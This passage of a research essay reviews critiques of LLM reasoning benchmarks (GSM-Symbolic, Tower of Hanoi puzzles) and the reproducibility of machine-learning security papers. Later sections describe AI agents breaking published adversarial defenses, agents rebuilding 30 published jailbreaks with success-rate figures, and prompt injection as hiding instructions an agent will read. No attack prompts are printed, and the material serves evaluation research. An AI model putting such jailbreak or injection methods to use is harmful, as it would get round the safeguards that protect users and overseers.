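drop = help from having seen the originals + extra difficulty of the altered versions + chance

Even if the whole drop comes from having seen the originals, it doesn't show that the model can't reason. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the original problems and can work out 80% of any it hasn't memorized. It will score 84% on the originals and, without memorized answers to help, 80% on equally hard new versions.

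Researchers who deny that models reason usually mean something subtler than that the models recall stored answers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) describe pattern-matching that can include abstract solution steps but falls short of formal reasoning. Accuracy alone can hardly show which of the two a model is doing, because a model that matched patterns well enough would score the same as one that reasoned.

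### Grade-school math with new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions, and tested 25 models. In another set, called GSM-NoOp, they added to each question a remark that was meant to be irrelevant.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an added remark |
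|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

They hypothesized that current language models can't perform genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate steps from their training data.

The first objection was that the drops could be due to chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, note that each original score comes from only 100 questions. For a model that gets 88% right, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12/100), or 3.2 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. Of the 25 models, they found that three did significantly worse on the altered questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant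 difference. When they compared seven models from different families as a group, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

Two of the four significant results are also doubtful because of what looks like a copying error. Mirzadeh and colleagues report exactly the same average and spread on the altered questions for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although the two models' scores on the originals are 17 points apart. The same is true of Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version, whose scores on the originals are 13 points apart. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, Gemma-7b was not among those with a significant change.

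In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that most of their results would not be significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who really understands a grade-school question will answer it correctly whatever names it contains, so there should be almost no random variation to allow for. That standard is reasonable for changed names but less so for changed numbers, since someone who understands a problem can still make an arithmetic mistake.

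A better argument for the reported drops is that both sets of questions use the same 100 templates, so a calculation that assumes 100 independent questions overstates the noise. Gemma2-9b's scores on the 50 altered sets had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, while independent questions would give about 4.1. Its drop of 7.9 points is 2.6 times the measured standard deviation and probably isn't chance. Długosz and colleagues used a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty, and found significant changes for 8 of the 20 models, including Gemma2-9b, when about one would be expected by chance.

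### Were the new questions harder?

The second objection is that the altered questions use larger numbers. One original question has 62 toys, but its template draws a number between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues tested two models on plain addition and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three calculations in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

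One template can't show how much harder the whole set is, and Mirzadeh and colleagues have evidence that arithmetic matters less for at least one model. They found that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9b correctly did 98.9% of the calculations it wrote out on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. Over three calculations in a row, that difference would lower its accuracy by a little under two percentage points, about a quarter of its total drop.

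Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the altered set are larger overall. After they adjusted for this, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant. They also tried four other ways of phrasing the worked examples that models see before each question, and five of the eight changes disappeared under all four. For two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, they found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. So the original paper was probably right about some models, but the evidence doesn't support its general conclusion.

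*MathRobust-LV* (2025) changes only the wording of problems, objecting that GSM-Symbolic changes several things at once. But Mirzadeh and colleagues had separated some of those changes, and scores stayed much closer to the originals when they changed only the names than when they changed the numbers. This fits both explanations, because changing the names leaves a memorized answer correct and the arithmetic the same.

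### The irrelevant remark

The drops on GSM-NoOp are large, and Ivanova and colleagues found them statistically significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many such remarks are ambiguous. If a question mentions that some kiwis are small, a reader may reasonably suspect that those shouldn't be counted. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the retest used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones in the same style. GPT-5.5 then labeled each remark, classing only 117 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant.

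On the unfiltered questions, the drops were close to those in the original paper. On the 117 filtered questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between zero and two points, and none of the losses was statistically significant. GPT-4o is the most informative because Apple had tested it too. Its drop disappeared even though the model had not improved, so much of the original drop may have come from the questions.

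But the filter may have removed too many remarks. A remark that confuses GPT-5.5 will often confuse other language models, so removing it could hide a real weakness. Claude Opus 4.6, the second auditor, kept about 36% of the remarks, though the drops were still not significant with its selection. People, not models, should label the remarks, preferably after answering the questions themselves. Some original examples show clear mistakes. For instance, one question gives today's prices, adds that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now, but o1-preview took 10% off today's prices.

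### Puzzles of rising size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of these puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and ten need 1,023.

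Shojaee and colleagues drew 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and used a program to check every move. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell and then collapsed to nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began around seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models started to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models fail to develop generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

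A widely read commentary in Communications of the ACM, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, went further and called the chances that models like Claude or o3 would lead to human-level general intelligence "truly remote". It also acknowledged that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. Each written move takes about 10 tokens, so a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, more than the 64,000 the models could produce. The objection is sound for the largest puzzles, but an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen corrected an earlier estimate that models would run out of tokens on much smaller puzzles, and argued instead that they stop before reaching the limit. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

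Shojaee and colleagues reply that stopping early can't be the main cause, because the models make illegal moves long before the end. With ten disks, the first error typically came within about 100 moves. But they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though there were too few trials for a precise success rate. The result shows that the models can produce the right method, but the method is famous and they may have memorized it. Shojaee and colleagues instead wanted to know whether models can carry out the steps themselves.

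The most serious error was in River Crossing, where pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. With three seats in the boat and six or more pairs, the puzzle has no solution. The original study included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues use only smaller puzzles in the revised paper, and write in its reply to critics that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs on. They maintain that their conclusion stands because models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

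### Small errors over many moves

A model doesn't need to lose its ability to reason for accuracy to collapse. Suppose it gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and one wrong move spoils the solution:

P(all moves correct) = 0.99^(2ᴺ − 1)

This gives success rates of 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and less than 1% for nine. The model is equally reliable at every step, even though the curve looks like a sudden breakdown.

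A constant error rate doesn't readily explain every result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues turned off the randomness in how it picks its words, so that randomness isn't the main cause either.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested a more realistic version on eight long, repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts. They assume that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cross a threshold and cause a mistake. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, roughly a noise level and the number of plausible wrong answers. It fitted most of the results well but failed on one task. They present it as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses. The good fit shows that the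 shape of the curve alone can't establish a failure of reasoning, though it doesn't prove that errors build up this way inside the models.

### What the replication upheld

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each setup. To get around output limits, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress. This part of Apple's finding therefore holds for at least one more model, and the length of the answers can't fully explain the failures.

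On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat when only solvable puzzles were used. It also did well with three pairs and two seats, the version that Shojaee and colleagues cite in defense of their conclusion. It struggled most with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. The failure at 11 moves therefore does not generalize from the models Apple tested to all reasoning models.

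### How long a result stays current

*GSM-Symbolic* appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and at ICLR in April 2025, about six months later. The NeurIPS 2026 deadline is May 6, seven months before the December meeting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, dates OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to October 7, 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro to April 23, 2026, a gap of six and a half months. There were probably other releases in between, since the version number rose from 5 to 5.5.

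A team testing GPT-5 Pro for a NeurIPS paper would have had 13 days between the release of the model's successor and the submission deadline. Even if the team reran every test in that time, the new results would be seven months old by the conference.

Careful corrections can take even longer. Długosz and colleagues published their reanalysis about 19 months after the original preprint and tested the same generation of small open models. Their work settles a good deal about *GSM-Symbolic*, but it can't show how a model released in 2026 will perform. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* was partly a response to people who still shared the 2024 results as if they applied to current models.

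The 2026 evidence is less reassuring for long puzzles than for school math. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on circuit problems that need a growing number of steps. Without tools, both still collapsed on the longest problems, but they stayed much more reliable when they could write and run code. The circuit problems differ from Apple's puzzles, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the weakness is similar.

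Other researchers now treat Apple's puzzles as an engineering problem. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, then studies how to keep them from making errors over many steps. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), however, warns that repeated exposure to a benchmark makes later improvements hard to interpret. Apple chose puzzles partly to avoid this problem, but the puzzles and their solutions are now widely discussed online, where developers collect training data.

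### One model or all of them

The claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks when it has to write out every move can stay true forever, but it matters less once people stop using that model. A claim about language models in general, such as that they can't reason, would still matter after the next release. It also needs much more evidence, because the next model isn't a random draw from the same population; its developers have usually tried to fix the weaknesses of the last one.

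*GSM-Symbolic* tested 25 models, but its results don't safely generalize to language models as a class, because one of the strongest was an exception. Most models did much worse as Mirzadeh and colleagues made the questions longer, but o1-preview scored 92.7% on the standard altered questions, 95.4% with one extra condition and 94.0% with two. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered Gemma2-9b's score by 57 points and o1-preview's by only 15.

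A more durable claim would explain how performance changes from one model to the next. Raju and Netrapalli fit the same formula to three models, adjusting its two parameters for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer errors than the other two, but its accuracy followed the same form of curve as tasks got longer. Researchers could test whether the formula holds for a new model by fitting it to results on short tasks and predicting results on longer ones. If the predictions failed, they would learn something about the class of models, even if the new model scored higher.

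### What altered problems are good for

Altered problems are a good check on benchmarks, whatever they prove about reasoning, because they help reveal when a public test set has ended up in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues give another example from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where people scored higher on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones but models scored lower. This suggests that the models had already seen some of the older questions. Despite their criticism, Ivanova and colleagues also consider GSM-Symbolic a useful benchmark because its templates can generate any number of new questions.

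The evidence that these failures matter in practice is weaker. None of these studies tracked a model in use to see whether a drop on altered problems predicted later mistakes, and there seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which it did. The results with tools suggest one reason the connection may be loose. A company that needs a long, exact calculation can have the model write a program, so the model's failure to write out 1,023 moves without one may never affect customers.

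Irrelevant details are a more promising alteration to test, since real emails and invoices are full of them. Before choosing a model, a company could take invoices that each candidate processes correctly, add remarks that its accountants agree should change nothing, and record how many totals change. It could then count the errors each model makes on ordinary invoices over the following months. If the models that did worse on the altered invoices also made more errors on the ordinary ones, the test would be useful even without agreement on what counts as reasoning.

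## Whether published results can be reproduced

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, tried to rerun the code behind ten years of machine learning papers from the four leading security conferences. They reproduced the published results for 59 of 744 papers, or 8%. Most of the other papers had no public code or came with code that wouldn't run, so one can infer little from the 8% about how many results were wrong. AI agents have since made this kind of checking much less work. In 2026, agents rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks, and the rebuilt versions had success rates that were on average almost the same as the published rates.

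### What happened to 744 papers

The study covers papers from 2013 to 2022 that train a model and report how well it performs. The sample includes papers on guessing passwords and on detecting websites whose cookie notices break privacy law, so its figures cover machine learning in security research generally, not just adversarial machine learning.

Olszewski and colleagues looked for each paper's code in the paper itself, on the authors' websites and through search engines. They found it for 298 papers (40%). They then followed the authors' instructions, spending at most one hour on setup and debugging and at most ten hours on training a model. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

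| Conference | Papers with code | Did not run | Same results | Different results | Ran, but something was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P | 61 | 30 | 11 | 1 | 20 |
| USENIX Security | 92 | 53 | 21 | 3 | 16 |
| CCS | 96 | 53 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| NDSS | 49 | 30 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 298 | 166 | 59 | 11 | 66 |

Of the artifacts (the released code, data and models), 56% didn't run and 20% gave the claimed results. The four outcomes in each row add up to one more than the number of papers with code, probably because of a counting error, but this hardly affects the percentages.

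The last column covers code that ran but produced no result to compare with the paper, often because files or settings were missing. One program meant to demonstrate a speedup printed only "DONE!". Only 70 artifacts produced results that could be compared, and 59 of these (84%) matched. That is much more encouraging than 8%, but researchers who package their code well may also be more careful with their experiments.

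"Did not run" means the code didn't run within an hour of work. The most common obstacle was outdated software. Many projects relied on the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, which the usual installation tool no longer offered. In 13% of the repositories, the instructions file was empty except for a title. One project had more than 70 files and no instructions, and its main file had been disabled. Another came without its data, and collecting new data required a $1,000 oscilloscope. By contrast, the team reproduced a paper on cookie notices in under ten minutes because it came with trained models and detailed instructions.

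With more time, the researchers would surely have got some of the 166 failed artifacts to run, so 8% is a minimum for the share of papers with reproducible results.

Researchers can also try to reproduce a result by writing their own code. Olszewski and colleagues cite a study by Raff, who tried this with 255 machine learning papers and succeeded with 62%. Those were different papers from a wider field, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. But Raff's result shows that a finding can still be reproducible when its original code is broken. Writing new code would be harder for many of the security papers, since 267 of the 744 didn't describe their model's settings at all.

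### What artifact committees have changed

Some conferences have committees that run the code of accepted papers and award badges. The usual badges certify that the code is available, that it works, or that it reproduces the paper's main results. Submitting code is generally voluntary, and the committee's verdict doesn't affect whether the paper is accepted.

USENIX Security was the first of the four leading conferences to set up such a committee, in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues tested whether authors at the four conferences released code more often from that year on. They randomly shuffled the data between the earlier and later periods 10,000 times, and 6.8% of the shuffles produced a larger increase than the real one (p = 0.068). The real increase was therefore not statistically significant.

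They conclude that the committees "have yet to achieve their intended goals", but the test can't support that. Three of the four conferences had no committee during the period studied, so the committees couldn't have directly affected most of the later papers. The test also used very little data. If it compared one figure per year, as the description suggests, there are only 120 ways to choose which three of the ten years count as "later". Even the most extreme pattern would then arise by chance about once in 120 times (p = 0.008), which is above the 0.005 level at which, by the researchers' own standard, a result begins to look significant.

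The test also covered only whether authors released code, not whether it worked. At USENIX Security, artifacts that the committee had reviewed worked more often than those it hadn't, but there were too few to test the difference formally, and authors whose code works are probably more willing to submit it.

The researchers also checked the committee's badges for 19 papers from 2022 and agreed with 15 of them. Most disagreements came from software that had changed since the evaluation or from files that only the committee had access to.

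A follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), gives a better comparison. It examined 2,009 papers across security topics from four other conferences. ACSAC and WiSec had had committees to evaluate artifacts since 2017, while AsiaCCS and Euro S&P had none. Of the papers, 579 (29%) had artifacts, and 35% of those artifacts ran. Only 3.9% of all the papers had a reproducible artifact, even though the researchers now accepted results within 10% of the published figure.

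WiSec's artifacts did about as well as those from the conferences without a committee. At ACSAC, more than 90% of artifacts eventually went through the committee, and artifacts that went through it were significantly more likely to run. A committee may help if most authors take part, but one conference is weak evidence, and ACSAC's authors may differ in other ways.

Even the highest badge doesn't guarantee that code will keep working. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tried to reuse 97 artifacts from ACSAC and PETS, a privacy conference. Independent evaluators had already used each artifact to reproduce the main results. About 12% had since disappeared or lacked essential parts. Of the complete ones, 27% needed resources that may be hard to get, and 22% failed to run within an hour. The researchers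 could reuse the remaining 43 artifacts (44% of the 97).

Of the 62 artifacts that were complete and didn't need scarce resources, about 43 (69%) worked, so a researcher with the right equipment might do considerably better than the overall 44%. But all 97 artifacts had worked for someone before, so nearly a third of these 62 had either become hard to run or had always depended on something about the evaluators' setup.

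All four leading security conferences have now adopted artifact evaluation. Olszewski (2024) lists CCS as starting in 2023 and NDSS in 2025. IEEE S&P also evaluates artifacts, mostly on shared research computers. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) say in *Living Artifacts* that such efforts have made artifacts better and more available but haven't yet led researchers to reuse them more. They propose keeping artifacts on public research infrastructure where other teams can run and extend them.

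### Defenses that are hard to retest

If a defense paper's code doesn't run, the published robust accuracy may stand simply because nobody has been able to attack the defense again.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues had trouble reproducing published results when they built *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can break published defenses against adversarial examples. They started with nearly all the papers posted on arXiv over ten years and narrowed them down. The figures come from the March 2025 version.

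| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Posted on arXiv in ten years | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial examples | Just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about defenses | 1,652 |
| Confirmed defenses with code, and sufficiently different from each other | 211 |
| Could be rerun | 46 |

After a few hours of work per defense, the researchers could run only 46 of the 211, or 22%, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They stress that this doesn't mean the other papers are wrong. The earlier drop from 1,652 papers to 211 is less informative and doesn't show how many defense papers lack code, because the researchers also removed papers that weren't about defenses and many near-duplicates, such as variants of adversarial training.

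In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers. Some papers propose several defenses, and some defenses have more than one implementation. An agent succeeded if it cut a model's accuracy to less than half its level without an attack. In March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 13% of the implementations, and one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 21%. The version published at ICML that July reported 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for the best combination of agents.

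Untidy code seems to have been a major obstacle. The agents also attacked 24 defenses rewritten as clear teaching exercises, and the best combination broke 87% of them. In the March tests, no agent could break any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Outdated software can therefore protect a weak defense from automated attackers as well as human ones.

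An agent's failure to break a defense isn't evidence that the defense works, and a success isn't always definitive, because the researchers sometimes used simplified versions of a defense or settings that weren't the best. The results also come from models well over a year old. Today's agents can already improve on published attacks and would probably break many more of these defenses. The March tests cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, so authors have little financial reason to skip such a check before submitting a paper.

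### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt by agents

Published jailbreaks look much easier to reproduce. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to read papers on 30 attacks and write new code for each. One agent planned the work, another wrote the code and a third compared the code with the plan line by line. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also consult the original code. Building an attack took 28.2 minutes on average.

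The researchers then measured each attack's success rate (ASR) on the same kind of test as the original paper, with the same target model and, where possible, the same judge. The mean gap between the new and published rates was only +0.26 points, but positive and negative gaps cancel in that average. The mean absolute gap was 5.7 points.

The difference between these two averages is easy to see in a few of the results:

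| Attack | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| PAIR | 62.0% | 64.0% | +2.0 |
| TAP | 94.0% | 86.0% | −8.0 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

These five gaps average +2.3 points because positive and negative gaps partly cancel, but four of them are at least 8 points in size. Of the 30 rebuilt attacks, 18 had success rates within five points of the published ones, and six differed by more than ten points. The typical discrepancy is about as large as the 5% gains that Rando complains about in new jailbreak papers, so a gain of that size over an older attack may come from the older attack's implementation.

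Some of the close agreement comes from the procedure. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published result, a more capable agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it. The researchers kept the new version only if it did at least as well as the earlier one, and they made no similar attempt to correct attacks that did much better than published, so the repair step could only raise the mean. It improved the average gap for the six repaired attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without it, the overall mean would have been around −1.5, which is still close to zero. However, the agents were working toward a known answer, which someone checking a doubtful result shouldn't do.

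Rebuilding an attack can also change it. The rebuilt SATA-MLM had a success rate of 88%, compared with 68% in the original paper, which was the largest overshoot. Fang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the new version, which did more to recover from failed attempts. The 88% is a fair measurement of the rebuilt attack, but it doesn't confirm the original result.

The choice of papers probably helped too. Fang and colleagues included only papers that used one of two popular sets of forbidden requests, and they compared one result from each paper. The attacks all work by sending text to the target model and reading the text it returns, so the agents had no large models to train and no old hardware to imitate. The oldest paper dates from October 2023. Olszewski and colleagues, by contrast, had to run code up to ten years old, and they didn't rewrite it when it failed. The two studies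 therefore suggest that a simple, recent method is fairly easy to rebuild when an agent can write the code from scratch, but they don't show that attack papers are more reliable than other security papers.

Access to the original code still raised success rates. Across five attacks, Fang and colleagues found an average success rate of 66.5% for agents that had only the paper and 86.3% for agents that could also read the code. The average in the original papers was 77.0%. For one attack, GTA, access to the code added 48.6 points. A researcher who rebuilt such an attack from the paper alone could easily conclude that the reported results were exaggerated, when the paper had only left out important details.

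### Matching numbers that are still wrong

Fang and colleagues followed each paper's own definition of success. This is the right way to test reproducibility, but it carries over any flaws in the definition. If the original judge counts empty or off-topic replies as successes, a faithful reimplementation will count them too. Likewise, a researcher can rerun a membership inference attack on WikiMIA and get the published score without learning whether the model leaks its training data.

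A reproduced result may also apply to very few models. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with a single judge, one attack's success rate ranged from 0% on one model to 100% on another. On GPT-5.1, the attacks' success rates averaged 29.5% and ranged from 0% to 94%.

### Models that change without notice

All 30 rebuilt attacks targeted closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Rando and colleagues describe unannounced updates to such models, and Fang and colleagues warn that the service may also answer the same request differently from one run to the next.

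Suppose a paper reports an 80% success rate against a closed chatbot, and a rerun a year later gets 30%. The rerun alone doesn't show why the rate fell. The company may have fixed the weakness, or the original figure may have been wrong. The judge may also have changed, since many papers use a closed model to decide whether an attack succeeded. In the rebuilt experiments, a GPT model judged 28 of the 30 attacks, including three for which GPT-4o replaced human judges.

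If the authors published all of the chatbot's original replies, other people could check whether 80% really contained the requested content. If so, the original measurement was valid, and the drop must come from a change in the chatbot or in how the researchers reran the attack. If only 30% did, the paper's original figure was wrong. The replies can't show whether the attack still works. For jailbreaks, authors may have good reason to share harmful replies only with other researchers.

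Researchers can keep an exact copy of a downloadable model and rerun the test years later. Meade and colleagues could therefore recheck the claim about jailbreak transfer for open models, but not for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But if researchers tested only downloadable models, they would learn less about the products most people use. A paper could include both kinds of model so that at least some of its results stay checkable.

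The rebuilt jailbreaks give limited evidence of how much silent updates have affected published results. The 12 attacks from 2023 and 2024 did 4.0 points better on average than originally reported, or 1.2 points better without the two versions of SATA. They should have done worse if companies had gradually blocked them, so silent updates don't seem to have undone most of these attacks on the models tested. The developers may have left older models mostly alone, or the rebuilt attacks may be stronger than the originals. Results could well differ on newer models.

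### A third of ICML in 19 days

Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes an attempt by volunteers to check a whole conference between July 15 and August 2, 2026. Participants chose papers accepted at ICML, had coding agents test the main claims, and published the experiments as "logbooks". An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim. The event covered all of machine learning, so its results aren't specific to attack or out-of-distribution papers.

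According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about a third of those ICML accepted. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of these papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It classed 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. For comparison, the 2026 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an official NeurIPS track, accepted 16 papers.

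The 51% figure reflects a weak test, because a paper with five claims counts even if only one was verified. The 12% figure reflects a much stricter one, but the other 88% didn't necessarily fail. Many results were inconclusive because materials were missing or the participants could only run a small version of the experiment. Participants also chose the papers, so the sample wasn't random. They earned points for each claim, which gave them a reason to prefer papers that an agent could test quickly.

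Hugging Face (2026) gave participants two points for fully reproducing a claim and two for fully falsifying it, which removed the usual preference for positive results. A small-scale test earned one point and an inconclusive one earned none, so the scoring rewarded clear answers over uncertain ones.

The rules also allowed participants to replace a closed model with a similar open one if the model wasn't the paper's own contribution, and the result could still count as a full reproduction. This makes sense for a paper about a general method, and it avoids the problem of closed models changing. For a jailbreak paper, though, using a different target model changes the experiment, because the attack could fail on the substitute and still work as reported on the original, or the other way around.

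Different teams often reached opposite conclusions about the same paper. Abid's summary gives an official count of 242 papers with conflicting results. In a reply to a post by ProCreations, who placed second, a commenter counted the public verdicts and found 405 claims, from 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The judge marked 267 claims as falsified in ProCreations' logbook, but marked 142 of those as verified in another participant's.

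In the commenter's example, two teams tested a claim from a mathematical paper. One tested it at the exact boundary value stated in the claim, using 60 model sizes, and found that it failed. The other used three sizes, tested mostly values away from the boundary, and reported that the claim held. The judge accepted both results because the evidence in each team's logbook supported that team's conclusion. Nobody had asked the judge to compare the experiments, although the first was clearly the better test of the claim.

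One language model, GLM-5.2, issued all of these verdicts, so any systematic error it makes could affect every paper. The organizers have frozen the verdicts, so later corrections to a logbook won't change them. The two leading participants submitted 363 and 352 logbooks, or nearly 20 a day each, so they can't have examined most of them closely. Hugging Face had people review logbooks before confirming the prizes, but that review covers only a small part of the total.

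Even so, the event uncovered real errors. The summary lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a method whose code optimized something different from what the paper described, and an evaluation distorted by the filler tokens that make texts equally long. Some authors confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers. But some of the supposed falsifications turned out to be wrong when checked. The verdicts are therefore useful as a list of claims to check, but authors shouldn't have to treat a verdict as a finding against them.

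Checking whether a paper's code matches its text may be a better task for agents, because a person can verify each finding quickly. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues tried this on 100 randomly chosen papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Code had been released for 87 of them, a much higher share than in the older security papers. But only 8 papers had code that the agents could find for every result they traced. The agents reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between what the paper described and what the code did.

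Eleven machine learning researchers reviewed 120 of the reported discrepancies and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. This suggests most of the reported problems are real, though it doesn't show how many the agents missed. A missing script doesn't mean a result is false, but a reviewer who learns that the code for a paper's main result is missing can ask for it before acceptance, when the paper's authors have the strongest reason to provide it.

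## Whether the field is progressing, and proposals to change what gets published

In February 2025, Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work on adversarial machine learning might bring no meaningful progress. They argue that problems involving language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than older ones, so new results don't build on earlier work. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken many published defenses. In 2025 and 2026, conferences and arXiv changed their rules, mostly to limit how many papers people submit. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these changes makes attack or defense papers more reliable.

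### Why results might not add up

Image classifiers gave researchers a narrow, shared problem, usually with the same small limit on changes to each color value. Real attackers don't have to respect that limit, so a classifier that resists these changes may still be insecure. But resisting them is a minimum requirement, and the shared limit lets researchers compare defenses published years apart, as RobustBench does.

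Language models have no comparable limit. Researchers usually let the attacker write any text, and some also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. It also isn't clear what counts as an attack. Someone who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful passage will get harmful text, but hasn't found a new weakness. If one defense stops 90% of attacks in single messages and another stops 90% in long conversations, nobody can say which is better.

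Strong attacks are also harder to find against language models. An attacker can improve an altered image in many tiny steps by following the gradient, but text consists of separate words and can't be changed that gradually. Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found stronger attacks on language models than programs did. This difficulty may be shrinking, since a year later AI agents in the *Claudini* study improved on the best published automated methods.

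The lack of a limit hurts defenders too. Without a limit or a formal definition of harm, they have no precise claim to prove, so they can't build certified defenses. Developers instead train models against known attacks or add filters, but they can't predict which new attacks these will stop.

Evaluation has problems beyond lenient judges. An attack that confuses the target model may also confuse the judge, which then marks a harmful reply as harmless and makes a strong attack look weak. A defense can also score perfectly by refusing every request, so researchers have to measure how useful the model remains. Accuracy on one test set is enough to measure this for an image classifier, but no single test covers everything people use chatbots for.

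Machine unlearning shows all three difficulties. It originally meant making a model behave as if it had never trained on a particular record, which researchers could check by retraining a small model without that record. Now they may try to remove everything a language model knows about bioweapons while keeping its knowledge of biology. Nobody can say exactly where one subject ends and the other begins, and a model that stops answering questions about bioweapons may still contain the information.

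Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, is better defined than some other areas. If the attacker wants the agent to send an email, researchers can check whether it sent one, but they still can't limit what the attacker may write.

The argument was presented at ICML 2026 under a stronger title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The abstract warns more cautiously that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". Poor measurement makes it hard to show either that the field is progressing or that it isn't.

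### Four reasons for optimism

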